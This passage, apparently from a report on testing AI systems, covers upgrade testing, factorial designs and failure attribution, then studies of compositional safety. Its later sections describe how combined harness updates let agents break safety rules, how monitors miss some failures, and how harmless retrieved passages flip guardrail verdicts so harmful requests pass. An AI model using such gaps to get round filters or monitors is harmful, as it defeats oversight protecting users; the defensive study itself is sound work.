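When a component has thousands of users, running every test suite after each small change is impractical. *RTP-LLM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba handles this problem for its inference engine, the software that runs language models and returns their answers. In September 2026 the engine served 6,337 business units and supported about 100 models.

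A change made for one model can affect others that use the same code. For each change to a shared part, the team therefore selects tests by asking which of the following it affects:

- the models that use the part
- the number formats in which those models store and process their values
- the ways of dividing a model's work between processors
- the paths that requests take through the system

The team then runs a broader set of tests before each release to check for effects on configurations the developers did not consider. These tests measure speed and check that the engine gives correct answers and releases memory properly when a request ends or fails.

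Alibaba also checks that the planned comparisons ran, because a report with missing measurements could look like a report without failures. When engineers change the testing software, they compare the lists of cases, hardware and settings to make sure no tests have disappeared.

After the tests, the team sends a small part of live traffic to the new version. The team compares its errors, abnormal outputs, speed and resource use with those of the current version. If there is a problem, the release stops or traffic returns to the current version. Guo and colleagues say that some bugs appear only under sustained traffic or on particular mixtures of hardware, which supports having this stage as well as the earlier tests.

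The account doesn't report how many faults the selected tests caught or missed. On one service, the share of failed requests declined over about 80 days of frequent updates, and by the end it was below 0.01% on nearly all days. That figure counts requests that ended in an error, such as a lost connection, so it is weak evidence about wrong answers. Bug fixes and other improvements also contributed to the decline, and the developers are assessing their own system.

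The retailer can only partly copy the selection method. Engineers usually want a change to an inference engine to leave a model's answers unchanged, so they can compare outputs with a reference. But a new base model is supposed to answer differently, and only the consumer teams can judge whether its answers are better for them. Selection is easier for the filter. If the safeguards team changes only how it checks outgoing replies, it can start with the test suites of the teams that use that feature and run the other suites before the release.

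### Testing the stages of an upgrade

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what each stage of such a procedure contributes. They used a simulated robot arm with separate software modules for grasping, aligning and placing objects. For each module they prepared six harmless updates and eight faulty ones, 42 in total. Some of the faulty updates required more permissions than before or made it harder to recover from a failure.

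Their full process first checks whether an update fits the existing system, then tests it in an isolated sandbox and runs it alongside the current version without letting it control the arm. If the update meets the limits, the system activates and monitors it, and returns to the previous version if it causes trouble.

The main experiment repeated six rounds of updates 15 times. In the final round, the rate of unsafe activations was 60% with immediate replacement and zero with the full process. The arm completed 72.9% of its tasks with immediate replacement and 67.4% with the full process. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers acknowledge that the experiment was too small to rule out a real drop in task completion.

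They then removed one stage at a time, a method called ablation. "Unsafe activations" means the share of activated updates that led to unsafe behaviour, averaged over five repetitions.

| Process | Faulty updates detected | Unsafe activations | Successful returns to the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full process | 75.0% | 0.0% | 79.6% |
| Without the sandbox | 58.3% | 12.5% | 66.7% |
| Without the parallel run | 66.7% | 6.2% | 74.1% |
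| Without monitoring | 62.5% | 10.4% | 52.1% |
| Without an automatic return | 75.0% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Without the check on recovery | 70.8% | 4.0% | 58.3% |
| Only the first compatibility checks | 50.0% | 16.7% | 41.7% |
| Immediate replacement | 0.0% | 40.0% | – |

Removing any stage increased unsafe activations, but the share of completed tasks stayed between 65.8% and 67.7% in every version of the process. A team that tracked only completed tasks would hardly have noticed a missing stage. The parallel run also revealed 40% of the problems detected before activation, including unstable retries that the sandbox missed.

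The numbers call for caution because only the first and last rows come from complete experiments. The researchers calculated the other six from the full process's records by ignoring the results of the missing stage. When they reran two of these versions, the results differed from the calculated ones by less than two points, but the method can't capture every way the system would behave differently without a stage.

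The paper also claims that removing monitoring did the most damage on all measures, but its table shows more unsafe activations and fewer detected faults when the sandbox was removed instead. Its figures for the full process show 75% of faulty updates detected and none wrongly activated. They don't account for the remaining quarter, which later stages caught, according to the text.

The researchers also invented the faults and simulated the "live" conditions. The experiment supports using several different checks, but its percentages don't predict what would happen with a refund assistant. Still, about a fifth of the attempts to roll back to the old version failed even with every stage in place, so the retailer should practise switching back before it needs to.

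### Who runs the consumers' suites

If the producer runs all the suites, every consumer gets its results at the same time and under comparable conditions. The producer can also find problems while still working on the new version. Small teams benefit most, because they may not have anyone free to test an update in the week it arrives.

But the model team would need a working copy of every consumer's harness, prompt and tools. The product team edits the refund assistant's prompt several times a week, so an old copy could give misleading results. Some suites may contain customers' messages that the model team shouldn't see. The consumers would also lose the benefit of held-out cases.

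If each team that uses the component runs its own suite, the tests use the current harness, and people who understand refunds can judge the failures. But every release then has to wait for the slowest team or go ahead without its results. Several product teams in Nahar and Lewis's interviews had no plan for testing the whole product, which gives some reason to worry about this.

In *AI Assurance*, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) argue that companies with several AI systems should build shared evaluation tools because they can't afford separate ones for each project. They all work for the consultancy Thoughtworks, and the paper offers professional advice without comparing companies that follow it with companies that don't. Still, the argument fits this case, because a shared service can automatically start every consumer's suite when a new model arrives, using that team's latest harness.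 The consumer keeps control of the cases and grading, and the producer receives the scores and any failed cases that the consumer is willing to share.

For 20 consumers with 610 cases each, running both versions once per case takes 24,400 runs, and running three trials per case takes 73,200. The service could save the old version's results and reuse them, but only until the consumer changes something else.

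### Keeping an old version or upgrading together

After the test, the coding team wants the new model immediately and the refund team doesn't want it at all. The model team could let the refund team pin the old version, which means keeping it while others upgrade. Or it could set one date for every team to switch.

Pinning lets the coding team gain almost six points without making the refund team lose almost 19. It also gives the refund team time to make repairs. The 29 broken cases may be valid claims that the new model refuses because of the old instruction "If in doubt, refuse". If so, the product team can rewrite the instruction and test again, preferably with some new cases.

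Temporary pins risk becoming permanent. Chen and colleagues note that software teams commonly keep outdated versions of the components they depend on. One reason is that updates whose version numbers mark them as compatible regularly break other programs. When teams stay on old versions, the producer has to maintain several, and each new filter or harness needs testing with all of them. A team that skips three releases will also face all their changes at once, which makes it harder to find the cause of a failure.

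If the retailer rents its base model, the refund team can stay pinned to the old version only until the supplier withdraws it. Badagi and colleagues point out that companies supplying models over the internet update and retire them on their own timetable.

Setting a common date for the change avoids most of these problems and gives reluctant teams a reason to start work. But the schedule then depends on the team with the most difficult problem. Either the coding assistant's team has to wait for the refund assistant's team, or the refund assistant is switched over before it is ready.

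A product can use both versions, but there is little evidence that this helps. Sheng and Lu sent the old model the 10% of requests that seemed most likely to break. Only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear net gain, which was 1.8 points on a benchmark of 164 programming tasks, or about three tasks.

A pin with an end date makes more sense for the base model. The refund team might get eight weeks, with an extension only if it can show which cases still fail and what it is doing about them. The filter needs a stricter rule, because a team that keeps an old filter also keeps its weaknesses. If the new version stops a kind of fraud already in use, the safeguards team should be able to shorten the pin to a few days. It would then have to help the consumer teams with any honest customers the new filter blocks.

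## Testing changes in combination and tracing a failure to its source

The upgrade test for a shared component compares the new version with the old one while everything else stays the same. But at the invented retailer, the search, model and product teams may each have a change ready in the same week, and customers will get all three at once. To find out whether the changes work together, the retailer needs a test suite for the whole assistant. When the suite reveals a failure, somebody has to work out which part to repair.

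### Building a suite for the whole assistant

A team that sees the same test cases every week can learn to pass them, so the system suite should be as hard as possible for any single team to tune to. The product team, which owns the suite, can start by making each case a whole customer request, from the first message until the assistant has dealt with the claim. The search team can raise its own score by returning longer passages, but a system case counts as a pass only if the customer gets the right refund.

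Past failures are a good source of cases. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which a team can find in its bug tracker and support queue. It reasons that early changes to a product have large effects, which a small sample can detect. But the refund assistant is already in use, and detecting a loss of a few points takes several hundred cases. Recorded failures also leave out those nobody noticed, such as a wrong refusal that the customer accepted. The product team should add requests picked at random from live conversations and have a clerk work out the right result for each.

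The graders should mainly check the final state of the orders and payments. Anthropic found that requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls made tests too rigid, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designer did not expect. For example, the assistant can look up the policy and the order in either sequence. The graders should also check the few steps that matter in themselves, such as verifying the customer's identity before paying.

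A case may also have more than one correct final state. Gorinova and colleagues criticise coding benchmarks that compare every solution with a single reference, since this penalises equally good alternatives. If the retailer would accept either a €60 refund or a replacement kettle, the case needs to allow both. Anthropic advises writing at least one reference solution that passes all the graders, to prove the task is possible. When a strong model fails a case in all of many trials, the case is usually broken.

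For each step of a run, the suite should record:

- the component that acted, and its version
- everything that the component received, including the system prompt and earlier messages
- its output
- any tool calls, with the replies

Teams often save only the outputs. But if the assistant wrongly refuses a refund, the output looks the same whether the model misread the right passage or never received it.

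Part of the suite should be a held-out test set. Suppose the retailer has 600 cases and withholds 200 from the component teams. The teams receive full records for the other 400 but only a pass rate for the 200. If their score rises on the open cases but not on the held-out ones, they have probably tuned their parts to the open cases. With 200 cases and a pass rate of about 80%, the margin of error is more than five points either way, so one disappointing result is weak evidence. When a team needs to see a held-out case to repair a fault, the product team moves that case to the open set and writes a new held-out case to replace it.

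### Two improvements that don't combine

Suppose the product team has written a new system prompt and the search team has built a new retriever. The table shows the share of system cases that the assistant passes with each combination. (All figures are invented.)

| | Old retriever | New retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 80% | 83% |
| New prompt | 82% | 76% |

Each team tests its change against the current assistant. The prompt change raises the pass rate by two points, and the retriever change raises it by three. With both changes, the assistant passes 76%, which is below both its current 80% and the 85% it would reach if the gains added up.

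The interaction effect is the part of the combined change that the separate effects do not add up to:

interaction effect = 76 − (80 + 2 + 3) = −9 points

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the same definition for three simultaneous prompt changes, subtracting the sum of their separate effects from the actual result.

The loss could occur because the new prompt has the model apply the first passage that fits the request, while the new retriever no longer puts the best match first. Each change would still work well on its own, since the prompt stops the model from mixing up rules and the retriever finds the right passage more often. With the new retriever in place, however, the new prompt lowers the score from 83% to 76% instead of raising it by two points.

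Neither team could have discovered this by testing its own change against the current assistant, however many cases it used. The statistician Ronald Fisher made this argument for factorial experiments, which test combinations of changes. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) quotes his statement that estimating an interaction requires testing A "both in the presence and in the absence of B". He also pointed out that such experiments use cases efficiently. In the four-way test above, every case helps measure both the prompt and the retriever.

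A negative interaction doesn't always mean that two changes interfere. Suppose the new prompt and the new retriever fix the same 20 cases out of 1,000. Each gains two points alone, and together they gain two, so the interaction is −2 even though nothing got worse. The interaction is also negative near the top of the scale, because two changes that each raise a 97% pass rate by two points can't reach 101% together. The retailer should also check whether the combination does worse than the better of the two changes alone, as it did in its own tests.

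Interactions are expensive to measure. Suppose each version runs on its own independent group of n cases, and s² is the variance of a single result, which is about the same in every group. Then:

variance of a difference between two groups = 2 × s² ÷ n

variance of an interaction from four groups = 4 × s² ÷ n

Measuring an interaction with the same standard error as a difference between two versions takes twice as many cases per group and twice as many groups, so four times as many cases in total. With 200 cases per group, the retailer's estimated interaction of −9 points would have a 95% margin of about 11 points either way, so the retailer could not rule out an interaction of zero. With 1,000 per group, the margin would be about five points. Running all four versions on the same cases usually reduces the number needed, as it does when comparing two versions.

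### Evidence of interactions in real systems

*Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Baltes and Treude, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lin and colleagues changed four parts of a coding agent's harness, namely its tools, memory, system prompt and middleware (software that connects the other parts). The agent solved more hard tasks with the memory changes alone than with all four changes together. The paper also cites an experiment that ran three models in three harnesses. In six of nine comparisons, changing the harness reversed the ranking of two models.

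Combining components can also work well. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), a harness with all the tested components raised one model's score from 42.88 to 50.25, a larger gain than any single component gave. Two of the components, one that shortens the context and one that hands tasks to general-purpose helper agents, lowered the score when added alone. A team that tested each component separately and kept only the successful ones would have left both out, though the experiment doesn't establish that they helped the full harness.

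Liu tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (a prompt telling the model to check its work). A small model answered 22% of mathematics questions correctly with tools alone, 43% with tools plus structured reasoning and reflection, and 24% with all five components.

Liu's data also contain evidence against strong interactions. On a set of questions that require several documents, a formula that only added up each component's average effect explained 92% of the differences between the 32 combinations. It also predicted combinations left out of the calculation better than a formula with an extra term for every pair of components. But the second formula has 16 numbers to estimate from 32 results, so its predictions may have been worse because of noise, and real interactions could still exist.

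The same experiment shows that a small sample can mislead. In Liu's first run of 100 questions, adding either structured reasoning or reflection to tools lowered the score (on a scale from 0 to 1) by about 0.07, but adding both lowered it by only 0.013, a positive interaction of 0.126. Averaged over ten runs, Liu's scores give an interaction of 0.045, almost two thirds smaller.

### Choosing which combinations to test

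Each optional change doubles the number of possible combinations, so eight changes give 2⁸ = 256, too many to test each on hundreds of cases. A covering design is a much smaller set of combinations in which every pair of changes occurs in all four on-off settings: both off, both on, and each on without the other. For eight changes, six combinations are enough.

Suppose the retailer's eight changes are the prompt (A), retriever (B), filter (C), base model (D), receipt reader (E), refund tool (F), context limit (G) and identity check (H).

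| Combination | New versions switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | A, B, E, F, G |
| 4 | C, D, E, F, H |
| 5 | A, C, E, G, H |
| 6 | B, D, F, G, H |

Each change is on in exactly three of the last five combinations, and no two changes are on in the same three. Any two groups of three out of five must overlap, so any two changes are on together at least once. Because the groups differ, each change is also on at least once without the other. Both are off in combination 1. Six combinations can cover up to ten changes this way, while five can cover only four.

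This design is good at finding faults that appear whenever two changes are combined. If the new refund tool crashes with the new receipt reader, combinations 3 and 4 will both fail badly. The design can also find a fault that occurs when one part is new and the other is still old, which matters if the retailer might have to withdraw one of the new parts.

The retailer cannot use this design to estimate the size of an interaction, because it would have to work out 37 numbers (the baseline, eight separate effects and 28 pairwise interactions) from six scores. The clash between the prompt and the retriever lowers the scores of combinations 2 and 3, but a better base model could offset the loss in combination 2, and the new refund tool could do the same in combination 3.

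The design can also miss faults that need three changes at once. Any three changes have eight possible on-off settings, and the design has only six combinations, so at least two settings are missing for every group of three. The version with all eight changes turned on is also missing. If the retailer plans to release that version, it has to test that version as a seventh combination.

A fractional factorial design needs more combinations but can estimate interactions. Baltes and Treude plan to test five extensions to a coding agent in 16 of the 32 possible combinations. From those they can estimate 16 numbers, which are the baseline, the average effect of each of the five extensions, and the interaction of each of the ten pairs. They have to assume that interactions among three or more extensions are negligible, and in support they cite a study of configurable software in which interactions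 between pairs were the most common kind. Liu found signs of an interaction among three components, but the confidence interval almost reached zero, and Liu treats the result as exploratory until repeated runs confirm it. For eight changes, the standard design of this type has 64 combinations.

The retailer could first run the six combinations on a modest number of cases to find outright breakages. It could then run the full four-way test only on pairs in which one part uses the other's output, such as the retriever and the prompt. Combinations that cause harm need tests of their own, because an average pass rate can hide them.

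### Tracing a failure by substitution

Once the assistant has failed a case, engineers can look for the source by replacing one component's output with a correct one and running the rest again. For a customer who wrongly received no refund, they would proceed as follows:

1. Restore the order records and payment database to their state before the request.
2. Rerun the assistant several times without any change, to see how often it fails.
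3. Restore the data again, replace the retriever's passages with the correct ones and let the later parts run.
4. Compare the success rates, put the original passages back and repeat the procedure with the next component.

The unchanged reruns are necessary because a language model may succeed on a second attempt by luck. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests diagnoses of agents' failures by rerunning the agents, and it compares each changed action with a placebo, a rerun that keeps the original action. *Replay Fidelity* itself studies which reconstructed situations are close enough to the original for such tests. If the payment database still contains a refund from an earlier run, the situation is not close enough, because the assistant will correctly refuse to pay again and the engineers will learn nothing about the original failure.

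A "correct output" here means the best output for the input that the component received. If engineers replaced the assistant's final reply with the right answer regardless of that input, every case would pass and they would attribute every failure to the model. A clerk should instead write the replacement using only the passages that the retriever supplied. If those passages don't include the necessary rule, the case still fails.

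The same method can divide responsibility for many failures. Suppose the retailer runs 1,000 difficult requests with the following results (invented figures):

| | The model's own answers | Correct answers from the passages supplied |
|---|---|---|
| The retriever's own passages | 60% | 80% |
| Correct passages | 75% | 100% |

Perfect retrieval alone adds 15 points and perfect generation (the model's part) alone adds 20, but both together add 40. The credit for the extra five points depends on which component the retailer improves first. If it starts with retrieval, retrieval gets credit for 15 points and generation for 25. If it starts with generation, each gets credit for 20.

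The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, averages each component's gain over all possible orders:

share of retrieval = (15 + 20) ÷ 2 = 17.5 points

share of generation = (20 + 25) ÷ 2 = 22.5 points

The shares add up to the full 40 points. In the simplest case, 150 of the 400 failed requests need only better passages, 200 need only a better answer, and 50 need both. The calculation divides those 50 equally between the two components, which attributes 175 failed requests to the passages and 225 to the answers.

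With more components, the calculation requires results for every combination of original and replaced outputs. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) does this for an agent with four modules, testing all 16 combinations of default modules and modules that use the model under study. Liu calculated shares for the five components in the same way. On questions that need several documents, tools contributed 0.177, while planning contributed −0.029, meaning that it lowered the score on average. Reflection contributed only 0.004 on those questions but 0.065 on mathematics, so a component's share applies only to the kind of task on which it was measured.

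The Shapley shares aren't enough to decide which team should make the repair, because they measure the gain from making each component perfect, which neither team will achieve. In the refund example, retrieval has a smaller share than generation, but the search team's repair could still be faster and gain more. Suppose the search team could raise the percentage of requests with the right passage from 80% to 90% in a week. The model answers three quarters of those requests correctly, so the assistant would pass 67.5% of all requests (0.90 × 0.75). The model team might need three months to raise the model's accuracy from 75% to 80%, and the assistant would then pass only 64% (0.80 × 0.80).

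The fault may also originate outside the components in the calculation. If the index contains an outdated policy, supplying correct passages will repair the failure, so the calculation will attribute it to retrieval. But the search team cannot write the new policy. Sometimes the easiest repair is in neither retrieval nor the policy. For instance, the product team could have the harness reject any passage without a current date. *ReplayRCA* makes a related distinction by giving credit for a change that repairs the outcome, whether or not it addresses the earliest cause.

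### How often studies isolate a component's effect

A company might hope to learn from published experiments which components are worth improving. Zhang and Chang searched for such experiments in late September 2026 and mapped 348 studies of decision-making components in language-model agents. Of these, 142 reported both a measure of the component's own decisions and a result for the whole task, though not always from the same comparison.

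Of the 33 whole-task comparisons examined closely, only nine, from four studies, documented that what happened after the component's decision stayed the same. Fifteen replaced a larger package of parts. Such a comparison can justify using the package but doesn't show which part produced the gain.

One of their examples, a system called Outcome Monitors, shows why this matters. It monitors an agent for signs of failure and sends it a warning with a list of recovery tools. Agents completed 90 of 320 runs with the whole package, compared with 35 without it. The recovery information explains most of the improvement the researchers could detect. When they sent warnings in every case, agents completed 43 of 114 runs with the recovery information and 30 without it. When they moved the same number of warnings to other moments, agents completed 32 runs, compared with 33 when the detector chose the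 timing, although this test could have missed an effect of up to about 18 points. A team that tested only the whole package might have credited the detector and tried to improve its timing.

Zhang and Chang used language models to help with the coding, and 78% of the 348 studies were preprints or repository records. The nine comparisons show how thin the evidence in this collection is, but they can't establish a rate for the whole field because the collection is not a random sample.

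Studies of coding agents have a better record on the simpler task of changing only the harness. Baltes and Treude examined 325 experiments from peer-reviewed papers, using language models for most of the annotation. Of the 226 experiments that compared harnesses, 191 included at least one comparison that changed only the harness. Such a comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one part of the harness. Also, only 15 of the 325 experiments reported the exact version of every harness they used.

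### Automatic failure attribution

Reading long records takes time, so researchers have tried automatic failure attribution, in which a language model tries to identify the component and step responsible for a failure from the records. A common test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents with different roles work on a task. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure.

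*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on the two parts of the benchmark. The short records average 9 steps and the long ones 29. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Agent, short records | Step, short records | Agent, long records | Step, long records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
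| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The best model found the right step in about half of the short records and two fifths of the long ones. That is far better than guessing, but a team that acted on every answer would often repair the wrong step. The test sets were also small. The percentages are consistent with 63 short records and 28 long ones, so one long record changes a score by almost four percentage points, and the ranking of the models is unreliable.

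Zheng and colleagues suspected that models have more of the necessary information than their answers show. They trained a simple classifier on small open models' activations, the numbers a model computes while reading. For one of these models, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of short records, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. A retailer that rents its model can't use this method because it has no access to the activations.

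More complete records help too. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures from three agent systems and recorded what each component received as well as what it produced. An agent that could search the full records found the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, it found the right step in only about 17%. Letting the agent rerun parts of the failed task, in addition to searching the full records, raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a small gain for the extra work. In these tests, the agent was given the task's correct answer. Without that answer, step accuracy fell to 26.1% with full records and 27.6% with reruns.

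People also disagree about where a failure started. Before discussing uncertain cases, annotators in the same study had agreement scores of 0.72 on which component was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as responsibility. Chen and colleagues blame a checker that misses an error it was supposed to catch, even if another component made the error. Under that rule, if the refund assistant's identity check lets an impostor through, the failure belongs to the check and not to the model that believed the impostor's story.

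Many failures have no single source. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that correcting any one of several steps might have saved the same run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined failures on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. It looked for the first change to the database that made the correct final state impossible to reach, and found that most failures had no such change. In those cases the agent failed by leaving something undone, such as issuing a refund.

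Some published scores are much higher, but they can be misleading. Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark, contains 12,326 failed runs, according to *ReCast* (2026). The benchmark's developers created each one by inserting a single error into a successful run, so they know what caused the failure. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

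*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives a reason to distrust high scores on such runs. In two of the benchmark's agent systems, a simple word-counting classifier that read the agent's reasoning one step at a time found 95% to 100% of the inserted errors. It did so without comparing steps, which an investigator would normally have to do to recognise a mistake. In one of these systems, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the inserted error. Models trained on that system's answers found at least 99.7% of the errors, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps.

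Results on inserted errors may therefore not carry over to natural ones. On another benchmark that contains both, a classifier that was given only the words of the current step found 65.7% of inserted errors and 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1, an older model, found 48.1% of inserted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. A company choosing an attribution tool should test each candidate on the company's own past failures, after engineers have established their causes.

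It makes more sense to treat the model's answer as a hypothesis and check it by substitution. *CausalFlow* (2026) did this on four benchmarks and found that between 68% and 84% of the steps it flagged had at least one repair that turned the failure into a success. *DoVer* (2025) also tests its hypotheses by changing the run, but reports that adding checkpoints, from which a run can restart, took considerable engineering effort. The retailer would avoid some of that work by building the harness from the start to store the order and payment data before each tool call.

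## Testing whether safe components make a safe system

A new prompt and a new retriever can each improve the refund assistant alone but lower its pass rate when combined. Combining components can also make a system unsafe. Suppose two more teams at the invented retailer each give the assistant a tool. The customer-data team's tool reads customers' records, and the communications team's tool sends email to any address. Each team approves its own tool, because the record reader can't send anything out of the company and the email tool can't access personal data. But an assistant with both tools can email one customer's order history to someone else.

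### A proof with three capabilities

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, addresses this problem with a short proof. A capability is anything a system can do, such as reading records. A rule lists capabilities that together make another one possible. Forbidden capabilities are those the system must never reach.

The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the set makes possible. An evaluator finds it by starting with the set and repeatedly adding the result of each rule whose requirements are all present, until no rule adds anything new. The original set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

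For the retailer, let r be reading customer records, e sending email to any address, and x sending customer data to an outsider, which is forbidden. The only rule requires two capabilities jointly:

r and e → x

The three closures are then:

- closure of {r} = {r}, so the record reader is safe
- closure of {e} = {e}, so the email tool is safe
- closure of {r, e} = {r, e, x}, so the combination is unsafe

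This kind of danger arises only when some rule needs two or more capabilities together. If every rule needed only one capability, anything the combined tools could reach would already be reachable by one of them, and the team that built that tool could have found it. A diagram in which each arrow runs from one capability to another therefore can't show this kind of danger.

Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied for decades how harmless permissions can combine to allow unauthorised access. The paper's contribution is to apply this idea to AI agents.

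The theorem proves that some combinations of safe parts are unsafe, so separate approval can't guarantee a safe system, however carefully each team works. It doesn't show how often harm follows, and nearly all combinations could still be harmless. Reaching x also means only that the assistant could send the data, which a well-trained model might never do.

Spera found at least one joint requirement in 42.6% of 900 records of agents using several tools, taken from two public benchmarks. Most joint requirements are harmless. In the paper's example of a travel assistant, booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check. Spera says the figure doesn't show that any safety incident occurred. Spera works for a company that sells AI products, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods.

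Spera's model has two limits that matter for the refund assistant. In it, every part of a safe set is also safe, so removing something can never cause harm. That makes sense for permissions but not for safeguards, because an assistant without its filter is more dangerous. Spera also claims that better component design cannot repair the failure, which is too strong. If the email tool could send only to the address on the customer's own account, the rule above would no longer apply. The theorem would still hold, because the narrower tool is a different capability, but redesigning that one component would have solved the retailer's problem.

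### Harness changes that are safe alone and unsafe together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for such failures in running agents. The agents' harnesses updated themselves from experience by adding to the agent's memory, rewriting its prompts and reusable instructions, or creating tools. In one of the paper's illustrations, which resembles the retailer's problem, one update adds Bob to a group of authorised users and another adds a bank account to those that the group can use. Bob gains access to the account only if both updates are made.

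The researchers took pairs of updates to different parts of the harness and ran the agent on the same request in four versions: the original harness, each update alone, and both together. A pair qualified only if the first three versions were safe and neither update alone stopped the agent from doing its task. They counted a failure if the fourth version broke a safety rule. To guard against chance results, they also checked the record of the agent's actions for evidence that the two updates jointly caused the failure. For groups of three updates, they tested all eight versions and required every version except the one with all three updates to be acceptable.

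| Benchmark | Qualifying pairs | Unsafe together | Qualifying triples | Unsafe only with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | – | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

Nobody designed these updates to cause harm. A test suite that covered every pair, as a covering design does, could have missed all 18 failures among the triples.

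The percentages are a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere, and Zhang and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate that. The third benchmark covers a broad range of tasks, while the others focus on tasks where the updates could plausibly interact, which may explain much of the gap between 14% and 1.5%. The 18.2% comes from only 11 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. All the agents used Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, and software wrote the updates. Human teams might notice that their changes affect each other, or they might not have time to check.

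The study also compared ways of preventing the 43 failures among pairs. Re-evaluating the whole harness after each update still let 12 through. A single test of the assembled system can miss such failures because two updates can both be present without the agent ever using both during the test. Checking every action just before the agent took it let only one failure through, but added 80 to 140 seconds to each task. The researchers' own monitor lists groups of updates that might interact and checks an action only when the agent is using every update in a group. It let three failures through and added 20 to 33 seconds. The paper claims that the monitor keeps the agent useful, but its comparison gives no task completion rate for an agent without monitoring.

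### The order in which models judge a case

Two systems can have identical components and permissions and still behave differently, because one model's answer becomes another's input. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that how the models are connected matters more for safety than the models themselves. It tests this claim on 5,760 invented credit applications, which cover every combination of 12 names, five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes.

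Four copies of the same model assessed each application, acting as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In one arrangement, they worked in sequence, each reading the earlier opinions, and the last made the decision. The researchers tried all 24 possible orders. In the other, they worked independently and another model, the judge, combined their answers.

With a small model of 3 billion parameters, the approval rate ranged from 67% to above 95% depending only on the order. With 70-billion-parameter models, it varied by 14 points. Approvals were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. The paper reports the size of this effect inconsistently, also giving ranges of 59 points for small models and over 21 points for large ones.

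Independent judgement removed the effect of order, but with the small model the system approved about 98% of all applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. It treated demographic groups almost equally only because it approved nearly everyone, so a company that checked only for equal treatment would have passed it. The 70-billion-parameter model did better, approving 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high ones. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that safety does not depend on the size of the model.

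Bajaj and colleagues also report that large models working in sequence agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none of the earlier errors. They conclude that later models defer to the first. That may be true, but copies of one model could also agree because they independently make the same mistakes.

The wording of messages between components also affected refusals. When an earlier model described a risk as slightly raised but acceptable, the risk manager refused 23% more often than when it received the same facts in neutral words. In the refund assistant, the fraud check might pass the model a similar note about an honest customer. The harness determines whether the model receives that note before or after it makes its own assessment, so the product team could change how many customers the assistant refuses without changing the model or the fraud check.

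### Filters that change their verdict when documents are added

A safeguard's error rate can also depend on another team's component. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five language models acting as safety filters. Three were versions of Llama Guard, a family of models built for filtering, and two were general models prompted to act as filters. Each filter judged 6,795 harmful requests twice, once alone and once with five Wikipedia passages added, as a retriever might add. The passages were harmless, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

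Every request was harmful. Adding the passages changed a filter's verdict on 10.9% of them on average, and 72% of those changes were negative flips, in which the filter let through a request it had caught before. Llama Guard 4, the least stable filter, changed its verdict on 24% of requests, and about nine in ten of those changes were negative flips. It missed roughly 19 more requests in every 100 with the passages than without them.

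The researchers also had the filters judge 54,179 replies from eight language models. Adding the passages changed 8.4% of verdicts on average, and in a sample of 150 changes, 64% were for the worse. Llama Guard 4 was the most stable of the three Llama Guards on replies but the least stable on requests, so a filter that does well at one point in the system may do badly at another.

A single passage was enough to cause most of the changes, so shortening the retrieved text would not help much. Telling the filters to reason longer or warning them about the added context helped only slightly.

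This problem can affect the refund assistant's filter only if the filter sees the retrieved passages. It currently checks the customer's message before the retriever runs. If the product team later changes the harness so that the filter receives the message and the policy passages together, the safeguards team's published miss rate would no longer apply, even though nobody had changed the filter. She et al. used openly harmful requests and encyclopedia text, so the retailer can't apply their percentages to fraud claims and refund rules. It would have to rerun the filter's test suite with its own passages.

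### Safeguards that miss the same requests

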